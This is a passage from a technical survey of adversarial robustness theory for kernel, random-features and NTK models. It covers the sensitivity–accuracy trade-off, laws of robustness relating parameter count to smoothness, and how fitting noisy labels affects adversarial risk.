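where $\|B\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $B$. β is 1 if the target depends equally on all directions, and close to 0 if it depends on only a few. Dohmatob and Bietti's formula for the relative sensitivity of the same model is

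$$\frac{\rho+\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(\rho-\rho^2)\beta}{2}.$$

At ρ = 0.5 and β = 1, the test error and the relative sensitivity are both 0.5. At β = 0, the formulas give a test error of 0.25 and a relative sensitivity of 0.375, but the correct relative sensitivity is 0.75.

A quadratic model of this kind has variance $2\|M\|_F^2$ and mean squared gradient $4\|M\|_F^2$. Relative sensitivity is therefore the model's variance divided by the target's. The NTK model is a least-squares fit, so its error is uncorrelated with its prediction and the two variances add up to the target's. It follows that

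$$\text{test error} + \text{relative sensitivity} = 1$$

for every β. The mistake comes from the proof, which uses $M = \tfrac12(PB + BP)$, where $P$ projects onto the subspace of the starting weights. This fits the parts of $B$ that connect the subspace to the other directions at only half strength. That function has a test error of 0.375, so it isn't the best fit. The best fit is $M = B - (I-P)B(I-P)$, which has the test error of 0.25 that Ghorbani and colleagues derived.

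The table compares the models at ρ = 0.5, using the corrected value.

| Model | β = 1: test error, relative sensitivity | β near 0: test error, relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.67, 0.33 | 1, 0 |
| NTK | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Fully trained | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 1 |

(For random features at β = 1, a simplified formula in the paper gives a relative sensitivity of 0.04, but the general theorem behind it gives 0.33.)

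In every case, the less sensitive model is stable because it underfits. When the target depends on only a few directions, the random features model learns nothing, so an attack cannot change its output. The fully trained network is the most sensitive because it has learned the whole target. Once the width reaches the input dimension, the NTK model also matches the target exactly, with a relative sensitivity of 1.

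Dohmatob and Bietti describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They derive that the sum is 1 for the fully trained network, for very wide random features models, and for the NTK model at β = 1. For these quadratic functions, though, the sum is 1 only because the variance a model explains and the variance it misses add up to the total.

### Does the initial function survive training?

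Dohmatob and Bietti also considered an NTK model that keeps its initial function. They state that this leaves the test error unchanged but adds the initial function's sensitivity to that of the trained model. In the main text, the added term is $(1+\|\Gamma\|_F^2)/\|B\|_F^2$, where Γ is the covariance matrix of the initial weights. A line in the appendix implies $\|\Gamma\|_F^2/\|B\|_F^2$ instead, because it sets the slope of the squared activation to zero.

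For $d = 450$ and $B = \Gamma = I/d$, one of the paper's simulation settings, the main text's formula for the constant gives about 451 and the appendix's gives 1. A direct calculation of the initial network's gradient gives about 450, which supports the main text.

However, neither constant should be added to the trained model. The initial function is $\sum_j z_j (w_j^\top x)^2$, with starting weights $w_j$ and random output weights $z_j$. Training adds a term of the form $2\sum_j (w_j^\top x)(a_j^\top x)$, where the vectors $a_j$ are free. Setting $a_j = -z_jw_j/2$ cancels the initial function, so the model can reach the same functions whether or not it starts from that function. With unlimited data, both versions converge to the same least-squares fit and have the same sensitivity. The proof measures only the term that training adds, so it includes the part that cancels the initial function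 but not the initial function itself.

Dohmatob and Bietti report simulations that match their formula. This would make sense if the simulations also measured only the added part.

Another result in their appendix shows that the initial function does matter when training stops early. They trained only the output layer and, as a stand-in for early stopping, penalized changes in its weights with strength λ, where a larger λ corresponds to less training. (This λ is unrelated to the one in adversarial training.) In a direction where the features have mean square $u$, a fraction $\lambda/(u+\lambda)$ of the initial weights remains. This remainder raises both sensitivity and test error, and it vanishes as λ tends to zero.

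Limited data can preserve the initial function even when training runs to convergence. In Melamed and colleagues' theorem, training on data in a subspace leaves the random weights unchanged in all perpendicular directions. Test images in the same subspace would not reveal this, so accuracy could stay high while the gradient remained large. Dohmatob and Bietti's Gaussian inputs vary equally in every direction, so whatever remains of the initial function also appears as test error.

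### Attacks that leave the target unchanged

A perfect model has a relative sensitivity of 1, but it makes no mistakes under attack if the correct answer changes along with the input. Relative sensitivity counts these legitimate changes as vulnerability. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) separates these changes from model error. It calls an attack consistent if it changes the model's prediction but leaves the score that determines the true label unchanged. This definition is strict because the score can change slightly without changing the label.

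For a linear classifier with a linear target, a consistent attack must be perpendicular to the target's weights, so it can exploit only the component of the model's weights that is also perpendicular to them. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with a typical length of 1 and the attack's ℓ2 norm is at most $1/\sqrt d$. An unrestricted attack can then change the prediction for 68% of inputs, however accurate the model is. If the cosine similarity between the model's weights and the target's is 0.5, the model misclassifies 33% of clean inputs, and by Vilucchio and colleagues' formula a consistent attack exists for 61%. If the similarity is 0.99, the clean error is 4.5% and a consistent attack exists for only 11% of inputs. No consistent attack exists if the model's weights are perfectly aligned with the target's.

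The same distinction applies to the quadratic problem. At β = 1, the target depends only on the length of the input, so rotating the input doesn't change the target. An NTK model with ρ = 0.5 measures the input's length in only half of the directions. An attacker can therefore lower the prediction by rotating the input out of those directions, while the target stays the same. If we restrict the gradient to such rotations, the relative sensitivity is $\rho(1-\rho)$ for ρ up to 1. It is zero for a model that has learned nothing, rises to 0.25 at ρ = 0.5, and returns to zero when the model has learned the whole target.

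## Do more parameters make a kernel model robust?

The models in Dohmatob and Bietti's regression problem had unlimited training data, so they never had to fit noise. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for a very broad range of models, fitting a finite set of noisy labels smoothly requires a great many parameters. But a kernel model with enough parameters may still be far from smooth. Whether extra parameters help depends mainly on the activation function.

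### The universal law of robustness

Suppose the inputs have length about 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1. The noise level is the average variance of the label once the input is known. A model whose mean squared training error is below the noise level by some margin τ must have memorized part of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke's law, which Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, restates and extends, is that with high probability every such model with $p$ parameters satisfies

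$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \tau\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. For inputs of length 1, it is essentially the model's highest sensitivity at any input.

A model generally needs about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ labels. To fit them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, it needs about $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. A two-layer network with $m$ hidden neurons has about $md$ parameters, so it needs about one hidden neuron per training point to reach $nd$.

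The proof compares how well a single smooth function can match noise with how many functions the model can represent. The law assumes isoperimetry, which means that the output of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays within about $L/\sqrt d$ of its mean on random inputs. The function's average product with $n$ independent noise terms is of order $L/\sqrt{nd}$, and the chance that this average reaches τ is roughly $e^{-nd\tau^2/L^2}$. Ignoring logarithms in the exponent, a model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if $p$ is at least of order $nd\tau^2/L^2$, and rearranging gives the law.

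The figure of 47 million assumes that the labels are mostly noise. If MNIST were a two-class problem with 1% of its ±1 labels flipped at random, the noise level would be 0.04, and the bound would fall to 1 at about 74,000 parameters. The figure also depends on the bound's constants, which Peter gives explicitly without trying to optimize them. With these constants, the bound for Gaussian data of MNIST's size with pure-noise labels exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than 50 parameters. The law is therefore a better guide to how the requirement grows with $n$ and $d$ than to how large any particular network must be.

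The condition is also only necessary. Too few parameters rule out a smooth fit, but training may not find one even if it exists. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, constructs a two-layer ReLU network of width $2n$ that fits the labels with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, provided the inputs are high-dimensional and well separated. So capacity is not the obstacle at that size. However, kernel training always selects the minimum-norm interpolant, which could be much steeper.

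### Random features at any width

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, calculated how steep that function is. For a fully trained kernel model with zero initial function, the sensitivity at a new input $x$ is

$$S(x) = \|x\|\,\|A(x)\,Y\|, \qquad A(x) = \nabla_x K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}.$$

They call a model robust if $S(x)$ stays bounded as the data and the network grow.

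Their first theorem is about the random features model, $f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m \theta_j\,\sigma(v_j^\top x)$, with random $v_j$ and trained $\theta_j$. It shows that, with high probability, the sensitivity is at least of order $n^{1/6}$. The width does not appear in this bound, so the model is not robust even when $p$ is far above $nd$ and the universal law no longer rules out a smooth fit. The theorem assumes that:

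- the inputs are independent, have mean zero and length $\sqrt d$, and satisfy a condition equivalent to isoperimetry;
- each label is a function of the input plus independent noise of fixed variance;
- the activation σ is nonlinear and smooth, and its derivative has a nonzero mean, $\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)] \neq 0$, for standard Gaussian $u$;
- the width is much larger than both $n$ and $d$;
- $n$ is much smaller than $d^{3/2}$.

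The last two conditions also include logarithmic factors. Even without them, MNIST's 60,000 training images exceed the limit of $784^{3/2}$, or about 22,000. The guarantee also grows slowly, since $n^{1/6}$ is only about 6 for 60,000 images. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU but allows close substitutes such as softplus.

### The interaction matrix

The proof first bounds $\|A(x)Y\|$ from below by a quantity that doesn't depend on the labels $Y$. The noise in the labels is independent of everything else, so it has a component along every direction in which $A(x)$ is large. With high probability, $\|A(x)Y\|$ is therefore at least half the noise's standard deviation times $\|A(x)\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $A(x)$.

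The next step separates the test input from the kernel matrix. Let $\Phi(x) = \sigma(Vx)$ be the vector of $m$ random features, where the rows of $V$ are the weight vectors $v_j$, and let $\tilde\Phi(X)$ be the training features after subtracting their mean over the data distribution. Bombari and colleagues define the interaction matrix as

$$\mathcal I(x) = \nabla_x\Phi(x)^\top\,\tilde\Phi(X)^\top.$$

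The matrix $\mathcal I(x)$ has one column for each training point. Column $i$ points in the direction that increases the centred similarity between $x$ and $x_i$ fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. Apart from a small correction, $\|A(x)\|_F$ is at least $\|\mathcal I(x)\|_F$ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the centred kernel matrix.

Finally, they estimate the size of the interaction matrix:

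$$\|\mathcal I(x)\|_F \approx \big(\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)]\big)^2\, m\sqrt{\frac nd}.$$

The calculation behind this shows that column $i$ is close to $(\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)])^2\,(m/d)\,x_i$, a multiple of the training input. A linear kernel would have columns of exactly this form. This form appears here because the wide random features kernel is a power series in $x^\top x'$ whose linear term has coefficient $(\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)])^2$. The model therefore fits part of the noise with a linear function, as ordinary linear regression would.

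Extra width doesn't help because it cancels. The interaction matrix grows in proportion to $m$, but the largest eigenvalue of the centred kernel matrix, of order $m(n+d)/d$, does too. Combining the three steps gives

$$S(x) \gtrsim \sqrt n\;\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

This is of order $\sqrt n$ when $n$ is below $d$, and of order $d/\sqrt n$ when $n$ is larger. The second expression falls to $n^{1/6}$ at $n = d^{3/2}$, where the theorem's assumptions end. (The paper's own last step replaces $n+d$ by $n$, so its formula $d/\sqrt n$ is valid only when $n$ is at least of order $d$.)

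### Why even activations behave differently

An activation is even if $\sigma(-u) = \sigma(u)$, as with $u^2$ or the cosine. Its derivative is then odd and averages to zero, so the linear term of the kernel vanishes. For random features with $n$ no larger than about $d$, a rough estimate of what remains is

$$S(x) \approx \sqrt{\frac{nd}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac nd}.$$

The first term comes from the randomness of the finite set of features. It matches the universal law's rate, since this model has $p = m$. The second term comes from the quadratic term of the kernel and is at most of order 1. Extra parameters therefore reduce sensitivity in this model until $m$ reaches about $d^2$.

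Symmetry has the same effect on the NTK. When training updates only the hidden weights, the kernel is $x^\top x'$ times the average of $\sigma'(w^\top x)\,\sigma'(w^\top x')$ over random weights $w$. For nearly perpendicular inputs, that average is close to $(\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)])^2$, so $(\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)])^2$ is again the coefficient of the linear term.

Bombari and colleagues proved a bound for even activations in a two-layer network of width $m$ with fixed output weights, built as the difference of two identical halves to make the initial function zero. The activation's derivative must be Lipschitz, $n$ must be much smaller than $p = md$, and $m$ can be at most of order $d$. The inputs satisfy the same conditions as before, and the labels can be anything of order 1, including pure noise. With high probability,

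$$S(x) \lesssim \log m\,\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac nm}\Big)\sqrt{\frac nm}.$$

Since $p = md$, $\sqrt{n/m}$ equals $\sqrt{nd/p}$, so the upper bound matches the universal law apart from the logarithm when the network has at least about one neuron per training point. Bombari and colleagues conclude that such a model is robust as soon as $p$ is large enough for the law to permit robustness.

That conclusion holds only in a limited range. If $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the upper bound is of order $n/m$, which is the square of the law's rate and so no longer matches it. And because the theorem limits $m$ to order $d$, it guarantees robustness only for training sets of up to about $d$ points, or roughly 784 images for MNIST. Bombari and colleagues describe the limit on width as purely technical.

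### The experiments

Bombari and colleagues compared the even activation $u^2$ with tanh, which is not even. They used Gaussian inputs with $d = 1{,}000$, and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with training sets of 400, 800 and 1,600 points. They averaged each result over ten trials.

On the Gaussian data, the sensitivity of random features levelled off with tanh as the width grew, but kept falling with $u^2$. The NTK models showed the same pattern, and their sensitivity with tanh levelled off at about ten times the value reached with $u^2$. The gap between activations was still visible on the real images. In additional experiments, softplus behaved like tanh and the cosine like $u^2$.

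The NTK theorem gives only an upper bound for even activations, so it doesn't rule out that other activations are equally robust. The tanh experiments suggest they are not, and Bombari and colleagues conjecture that the symmetry of even activations may be essential.

### Memorization in very wide networks

In *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, Dohmatob (2021) had already proved a lower bound for infinitely wide networks that covers many activations without this symmetry. The bound assumes that inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and labels are noisy. A model memorizes the data if its training error is at most half the lowest test error that any predictor could achieve. Dohmatob measures sensitivity by the root-mean-square gradient along the sphere instead of the Lipschitz constant, because a function can be extremely steep where there is almost no data and still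 be robust in practice.

When $d$ exceeds $n$ by a constant factor, the theorem implies that every memorizing model that is a weighted sum of kernel similarities to the training points has sensitivity at least of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. This holds for random features and the NTK, including norm-penalized models that still memorize. For random features with ReLU, Dohmatob proved that the minimum-norm interpolant attains this rate.

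A small example shows where $\sqrt n$ comes from. Suppose there are 400 training inputs in 1,000 dimensions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, with labels of ±1 chosen at random. For the infinitely wide ReLU network with trained hidden weights, the kernel matrix is half the identity matrix, as in the earlier example with two training points. At a typical test input, which is almost perpendicular to every training input, the gradient is close to

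$$\nabla_x f(x) \approx \frac12\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

With ReLU, the gradient has length $\sqrt n/2 = 10$. If $u^2$ replaces ReLU, the kernel becomes $4(x^\top x')^2$, the predictor is $\sum_i y_i (x^\top x_i)^2$, and the gradient is $2\sum_i y_i (x^\top x_i)\,x_i$. Because each $x^\top x_i$ is small, this gradient's typical length is only $2\sqrt{n/d}$, or about 1.3.

The table compares the theorems, ignoring logarithms.

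| Result | Activation | Width and data | Labels | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombari and colleagues, random features | derivative has nonzero mean | $m$ far above $n$ and $d$; $n$ far below $d^{3/2}$ | noisy | at least $n^{1/6}$ |
| Bombari and colleagues, NTK | even | $m$ between about $n$ and $d$ | any of order 1 | at most $\sqrt{n/m}$ |
| Dohmatob, random features and NTK | kernel has a linear term | $m$ infinite; $n$ below $d$ | noisy | at least $\sqrt n$ |
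| Dohmatob, NTK | ReLU, tanh, absolute value and others | $m$ of order $d$ and at most of order $n$ | noisy | at least $\sqrt{n/m}$ |

The choice of activation explains why Dohmatob's infinite-width theorem proves that memorizing NTK models are sensitive, while Bombari and colleagues' NTK theorem proves that they can be robust. Dohmatob requires the kernel to have a positive slope for inputs at right angles, which means it must have a linear term. ReLU and tanh satisfy this condition, but the absolute value does not because it is even.

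The two papers also differ in three less important ways. Dohmatob's inputs have length 1 and Bombari and colleagues' have length $\sqrt d$, but multiplying the gradient by the input's length makes the results comparable. Dohmatob's theorem requires noisy labels, but Bombari and colleagues' NTK theorem also allows them, so noise cannot explain the better result in the second theorem. One theorem assumes infinite width and the other a width of at most order $d$, but in the example above, the infinitely wide network with activation $u^2$ still has low sensitivity.

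Dohmatob's finite-width NTK bound, $\sqrt{n/m}$, is much lower than $\sqrt n$, but the two are compatible because both are lower bounds. The finite-width bound is probably loose for activations such as tanh when $n$ is close to $d$, because the linear term is present at finite width too. The plateau in Bombari and colleagues' tanh experiments also suggests that the bound is loose.

Extra parameters can still help any of these models near the interpolation threshold, where the number of parameters equals the number of training points. In Dohmatob's experiments with $d = 50$ and $m = 40$, the NTK model's sensitivity rose sharply around $n = 2{,}000$, which equals $md$. The likely cause is a nearly singular kernel matrix. Dohmatob proved that, for random features without a penalty, sensitivity divided by $\sqrt n$ becomes unbounded at $n = m$. Moving away from the threshold or penalizing the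 model's norm removes the spike. All these theorems assume that the dimension grows with the data; in a fixed dimension, sensitivity can diverge for other reasons.

### Low sensitivity and small outputs

Bounded sensitivity protects a classifier only if its outputs are not close to zero. In the example with 400 training points, the ReLU model's output at a random test input is typically about 0.32 and its gradient has length 10, so a change of about 0.032 is enough to reach the decision boundary. The model with activation $u^2$ has a gradient of only 1.3, but its typical output is 0.035, so a change of about 0.027 is enough. An attacker can flip either model's prediction by changing the input by about 3% of its length.

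The even model is less sensitive here because it predicts almost zero away from the training points. It has memorized 400 random labels without affecting its predictions elsewhere, which is desirable for pure noise. But an even model would also miss a real linear pattern, because its activation forces it to give $x$ and $-x$ the same output. Kernel models can learn more from a few hundred real images than this example suggests, because real images are far from uniform on a sphere. Still, a fair comparison between activations would need to report accuracy or distance to the decision boundary alongside sensitivity.

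A recent law for classifiers, from Peter, von Berg and colleagues (2026), bounds that distance. If a classifier fits all $n$ training labels, its expected distance to the decision boundary is at most of order $p/(n\sqrt d)$. Here $p$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in a finite class, and must be at least $n$. At $p = n$ the bound is of order $1/\sqrt d$, as in the example. $p$ must reach about $n\sqrt d$ for the bound to allow a distance of order 1. For MNIST this is 1.7 million, compared with 47 million under the original law. As with the original law, this is a necessary condition.

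### Newer versions of the law

Most recent work relaxes the assumptions of the universal law. Bubeck and Sellke assumed weights of at most polynomial size and showed that three-layer networks with unbounded weights can violate the law. Shmalo proved that two-layer networks with ReLU or any other continuous piecewise-linear activation obey it whatever their weights, and so must have a Lipschitz constant of order $\tau\sqrt{n/m}$, up to one logarithmic factor. This proves most of an earlier conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj for these activations.

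Shmalo's argument uses the kinks that ReLU neurons create. Kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot have a kink sharper than $2L$. This limits how many such functions the network can represent, even with huge weights. One version of the theorem replaces the width with the number of distinct kinks in the final function, so duplicating neurons adds parameters without making a smoother fit possible.

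The form of the data matters more. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for arbitrary bounded data. This bound lacks the factor $d$, so it no longer requires more than about $n$ parameters. Peter kept the full rate under a weaker concentration condition, which covers suitably scaled log-concave distributions with a small loss. Peter also extended the law to dependent inputs and several outputs. For data made of distinct clusters, Peter's bound depends on the clusters' average concentration instead of that of the worst cluster. Peter also cites a 2024 extension to pruned networks by Kumar, Luo and Sellke, in which the effective number of parameters includes the information that the choice of pruned weights carries about the data.

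These laws all give lower bounds, so they leave open whether a trained kernel model is robust. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about random features, but only because it redefines robustness as how well the kernel quantifies uncertainty. It finds that wide random features and NTK models can both approach the best possible score with suitable regularization. This is compatible with Bombari and colleagues' theorem, which concerns how far an attack can move the prediction.

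## Does fitting noisy labels exactly make a kernel model fragile?

The previous section's lower bounds show that kernel models that fit noisy labels can be very sensitive, but sensitivity alone does not determine how wrong their predictions become under attack. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, bounded this error for ReLU networks in the kernel regime as the training set grows and the number of input dimensions stays fixed. With early stopping, such a network is about as robust as any method can be. If it trains until it fits every noisy label, its error under attack eventually grows with the amount of data. This second result applies only when there is enough data for the attacker to reach noisy training points, which takes a very large training set in more than a few dimensions.

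### Adversarial risk and benign overfitting

Suppose each label is $y_i = f_*(x_i) + \xi_i$, where $f_*$ is the true function and $\xi_i$ is random noise with standard deviation ν. The adversarial risk of a model $f$ is its mean squared error when an attacker may move each test input by up to $r$:

$$R_r(f) = \mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\big(f(x') - f_*(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

This formula compares the prediction at the attacked input with the true value at the original input. Even a perfect model has some adversarial risk, because $f_*$ changes between $x$ and $x'$. At $r = 0$, the formula gives the standard risk, which is the ordinary prediction error.

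In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training labels exactly, but its standard risk tends to zero as the training set grows. The ReLU NTK does not overfit benignly when the input dimension is fixed. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves that the standard risk of the kernel's minimum-norm interpolant stays above a constant multiple of the noise variance.

In one dimension, when the training points are dense, the interpolant roughly joins neighbouring labels with straight lines. Each prediction is then a weighted average of two noisy labels, and the mean squared error is about two thirds of the noise variance, however many training points there are. Overfitting is benign only if the fitted noise does not affect predictions away from the training points.

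### What early stopping achieves

Hou and colleagues first work out how well any method could do. They assume that $f_*$ has Sobolev smoothness $s$, which roughly means that its derivatives up to order $s$ have a finite mean square. For inputs spread over the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, the lowest adversarial risk that a method can guarantee for all such functions is, up to constant factors,

$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

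The first term comes from the change in the true function over a distance $r$, which no method can avoid. The second is the usual statistical error from learning with $n$ noisy examples.

They then show that a wide ReLU network can reach this rate. The functions that its NTK can represent with finite norm form a Sobolev space of smoothness $(d+1)/2$, whatever the depth. Their network has biases, at least two hidden layers and an initial function of zero. They average the loss over the training points, so the exponential in the closed-form predictor becomes $e^{-t\Theta(X,X)/n}$. For $s > d/2$, stopping at time

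$$t = n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$$

gives the best possible rate. The condition on $s$ ensures that the true function is bounded.

For example, let $d = 5$, $s = 3$ and $n = 10{,}000$. The stopping time is about 150 and the statistical error is about 0.007, both up to constants. An attack with $r = 0.05$ adds about 0.0025, so the statistical error is the larger term.

These numbers follow from the kernel's spectrum. The eigenvalues fall roughly as $j^{-(d+1)/d}$, and training fits large-eigenvalue directions first, so by $t = 150$ it has fitted about 66 of the 10,000 directions. Fitting each direction also fits about $1/n$ of the noise variance, for a total of $66/10{,}000$, or about 0.007. Training to convergence would fit the noise in all the other directions too.

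The stopping time does not depend on $r$, so the time that is best for ordinary prediction is also best under attack, up to a constant factor. However, it depends on $s$, which is usually unknown. Hou and colleagues give a method that adapts to an unknown $s$ but loses some logarithmic factors. It uses penalized kernel regression followed by a filter that removes high frequencies, rather than a network stopped early.

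The proof also requires an enormous width. Its bound on the gap between the network and its kernel shrinks only as $m^{-1/12}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a network about a trillion times as wide. The true gap may be much smaller than the bound.

### What the attacker finds at convergence

If training continues to convergence, the network becomes the minimum-norm interpolant. For Gaussian noise and a bounded true function, Hou and colleagues proved that its adversarial risk is at least of order

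$$\log(n r^d)$$

when $nr^d$ tends to infinity. The quantity $nr^d$ is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. At each of these points, the model outputs the noisy label. The attacker can therefore move the input to whichever point has the largest error, and the largest of $k$ Gaussian errors grows as $\sqrt{\log k}$. Squaring this gives the bound.

For a one-dimensional example, take 400 training points on the unit interval, label noise with standard deviation 0.3 and $r = 0.05$. About 40 training points lie within $r$ of a typical input. The largest of their 40 label errors averages about 0.65, so the attacker can cause a squared error of at least about 0.42, even if the true function is constant. The standard risk is only 0.06, two thirds of the noise variance. With ten times as much data, about 400 points would lie within $r$, and the largest label error would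 average about 0.89.

The risk therefore grows without limit, but very slowly. This growth depends on the noise being unbounded. If the noise came from randomly flipping ±1 labels, the largest error within the adversary's reach would be bounded, and the same argument would give only a constant lower bound.

The proof assumes only that the function fits the noisy labels exactly, not that it has minimum norm, so it also applies to any other kernel model or network that fits them exactly.

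Hou and colleagues also show that this can happen before training converges. The same lower bound holds after time $n^{1+6/d}$, when the network is very close to the interpolant. In the five-dimensional example, this time is about 630 million, compared with a stopping time of 150. The damage probably starts much earlier. For inputs on a $d$-dimensional sphere, Haas and colleagues proved that even the standard risk stops improving with more data if training lasts beyond a constant multiple of $n^{(d+1)/d}$, which is about 63,000 here.

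### A kernel that overfits benignly but is still fragile

Since the ReLU NTK interpolant predicts poorly even without an attack, its high adversarial risk could simply reflect ordinary overfitting. A kernel that Haas and colleagues designed separates the two effects. They add a narrow spike to a smooth kernel:

$$K(x,x') = \Theta(x,x') + \rho\,K_{\text{spike}}(x,x').$$

The spike is so narrow that $K_{\text{spike}}$ is almost zero between different training points, and its kernel matrix is close to the identity. The interpolant's coefficients are then $c \approx (\Theta(X,X) + \rho I)^{-1}Y$. Away from the training points the spikes vanish, which leaves $\Theta(x,X)\,c$, the prediction of ridge regression, which penalizes the norm of the function and does not fit the noise exactly. At training point $x_i$, the spike adds $\rho c_i$, the difference between the ridge prediction and the noisy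 label.

If ρ and the spike width shrink at suitable rates, the interpolant's standard risk tends to zero in any fixed dimension. Hou and colleagues used the ReLU NTK as the smooth part, with $\rho = n^{-1/5}$ and spikes of width $n^{-3/d}$, and showed that the interpolant's adversarial risk still grows at least as fast as $\log(nr^d)$.

In the five-dimensional example, each spike is about 0.004 wide. If inputs are uniform, about one in 20 million test inputs lands within that distance of a training point. But about 1.6% of test inputs have a training point within $r = 0.05$, so an attacker who can move inputs that far can push many more of them into a spike than would land there by chance.

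Haas and colleagues produced the same effect in a network by adding a small, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the ReLU function. They trained a two-layer network with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. The network fitted all the points and had nearly optimal test error, while an ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully. An attacker could exploit the spikes that make this possible.

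### How much fitting is too much?

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, asked how well the best possible interpolating method could do. They allow a model to miss each training label by at most δ, so $\delta = 0$ means an exact fit. Their true functions have bounded derivatives up to a given order. For Gaussian noise, the best such model has an adversarial risk equal to the best rate for unrestricted methods plus an extra cost of

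$$\int \mathbb E\Big[\max_{i:\,\|x_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\Big]\,dx,$$

up to constant factors, where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. This is the average, over inputs, of the largest squared noise within reach after subtracting the allowed error. The table gives its size.

| Allowed training error δ | Extra adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| Above a large enough multiple of $\nu\sqrt{\log n}$ | No effect on the best rate |
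| Between a constant and $(\log n)^a$, with $a < 1/2$ | Shrinks more slowly than any power of $n$, if $r$ is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$ |
| Below a constant multiple of ν | Of order $nr^d$ when $nr^d$ is small, and $\log(nr^d)$ when $nr^d$ is well above $\log n$ |

Peng and Yang describe the first case as showing that mild interpolation is harmless. However, the allowed error in this case is greater than the largest of 10,000 Gaussian errors, which is about 4ν. The model can therefore stay within the allowed error without fitting any of the noise, so this case hardly counts as interpolation.

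The third case fills a gap in the five-dimensional example. At $r = 0.05$, $r^d$ is about $3\times10^{-7}$, so $nr^d$ is only 0.003 for 10,000 training points. The logarithmic lower bound is uninformative until $n$ passes about 3.2 million, but Peng and Yang's result also covers smaller training sets. A five-dimensional ball of radius $r$ has a volume of about $5.3\,r^5$, so at $n = 10{,}000$ about 1.6% of test inputs have a noisily labeled training point within distance $r$. For noise of variance 1, an exact fit therefore adds about 0.016 to the error under attack. That is more than the statistical error of 0.007, although the latter figure ignores constant factors. Even the best interpolant would lose some robustness under this attack, and the ReLU NTK interpolant would do worse because it also overfits between the training points.

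More data eventually makes any exact interpolant less robust to an attack of fixed radius $r$, because more noisy training points fall within that radius. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". When $nr^d$ is large enough, an interpolant can do worse than predicting zero everywhere. Increasing the dimension $d$ while $n$ and $r$ stay fixed has the opposite effect, because it spreads the training points further apart.

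### Experiments with interpolants and early stopping

Peng and Yang compared several methods on one-dimensional inputs between −2 and 2, with $f_*(x) = x^3 - x$, noise of variance 0.5 and 80 training points. The table shows the median risk over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Fit to training labels | Risk at $r = 0$ | Risk at $r = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smooths over noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
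| Same, with values at training points moved to within 0.3 of the labels | Near | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer ReLU network with the smallest weights | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The second and third methods are almost as accurate as the first without an attack, but much less accurate under a small one. The curse of sample size also appeared for another target at $r = 0.1$, where increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points raised the singular-kernel method's risk from 1.233 to 2.246 but lowered the first method's risk from 0.191 to 0.121.

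Hou and colleagues tracked adversarial risk during training with the exact ReLU NTK, at $r = 0$, 0.02 and 0.05. They used three datasets: a noisy sine wave in one dimension, a noisy sine of the average coordinate in five dimensions, and medical records with ten measurements for predicting diabetes progression. In every case, the risk fell and then rose. The rise was steep on the one-dimensional data, while on the other two datasets the risk levelled off at a high value.

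Only the one-dimensional result is good evidence for their lower bound, although they take all three curves as support for it. With 400 uniform training points in five dimensions, fewer than one test input in 1,000 has a training point within 0.05. The attacker can almost never reach a noisy label, so most of the rise must come from ordinary overfitting between the points.

They also trained an actual network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons on ten one-dimensional points. Its adversarial loss fell and then rose in the same way. When training stopped early, the learned function followed the true one smoothly, but by the end of training it had sharp peaks at the noisy labels. Ten points are too few to test how the risk grows with $n$, but the experiment shows the mechanism in a finite network.

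Hou and colleagues then tried to repair overfitted models by smoothing their predictions. For each test input, they added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 many times, discarded the most extreme predictions and combined the rest. In one dimension, this kept the risk stable even after very long training, but the method performed poorly on the five-dimensional and diabetes data.

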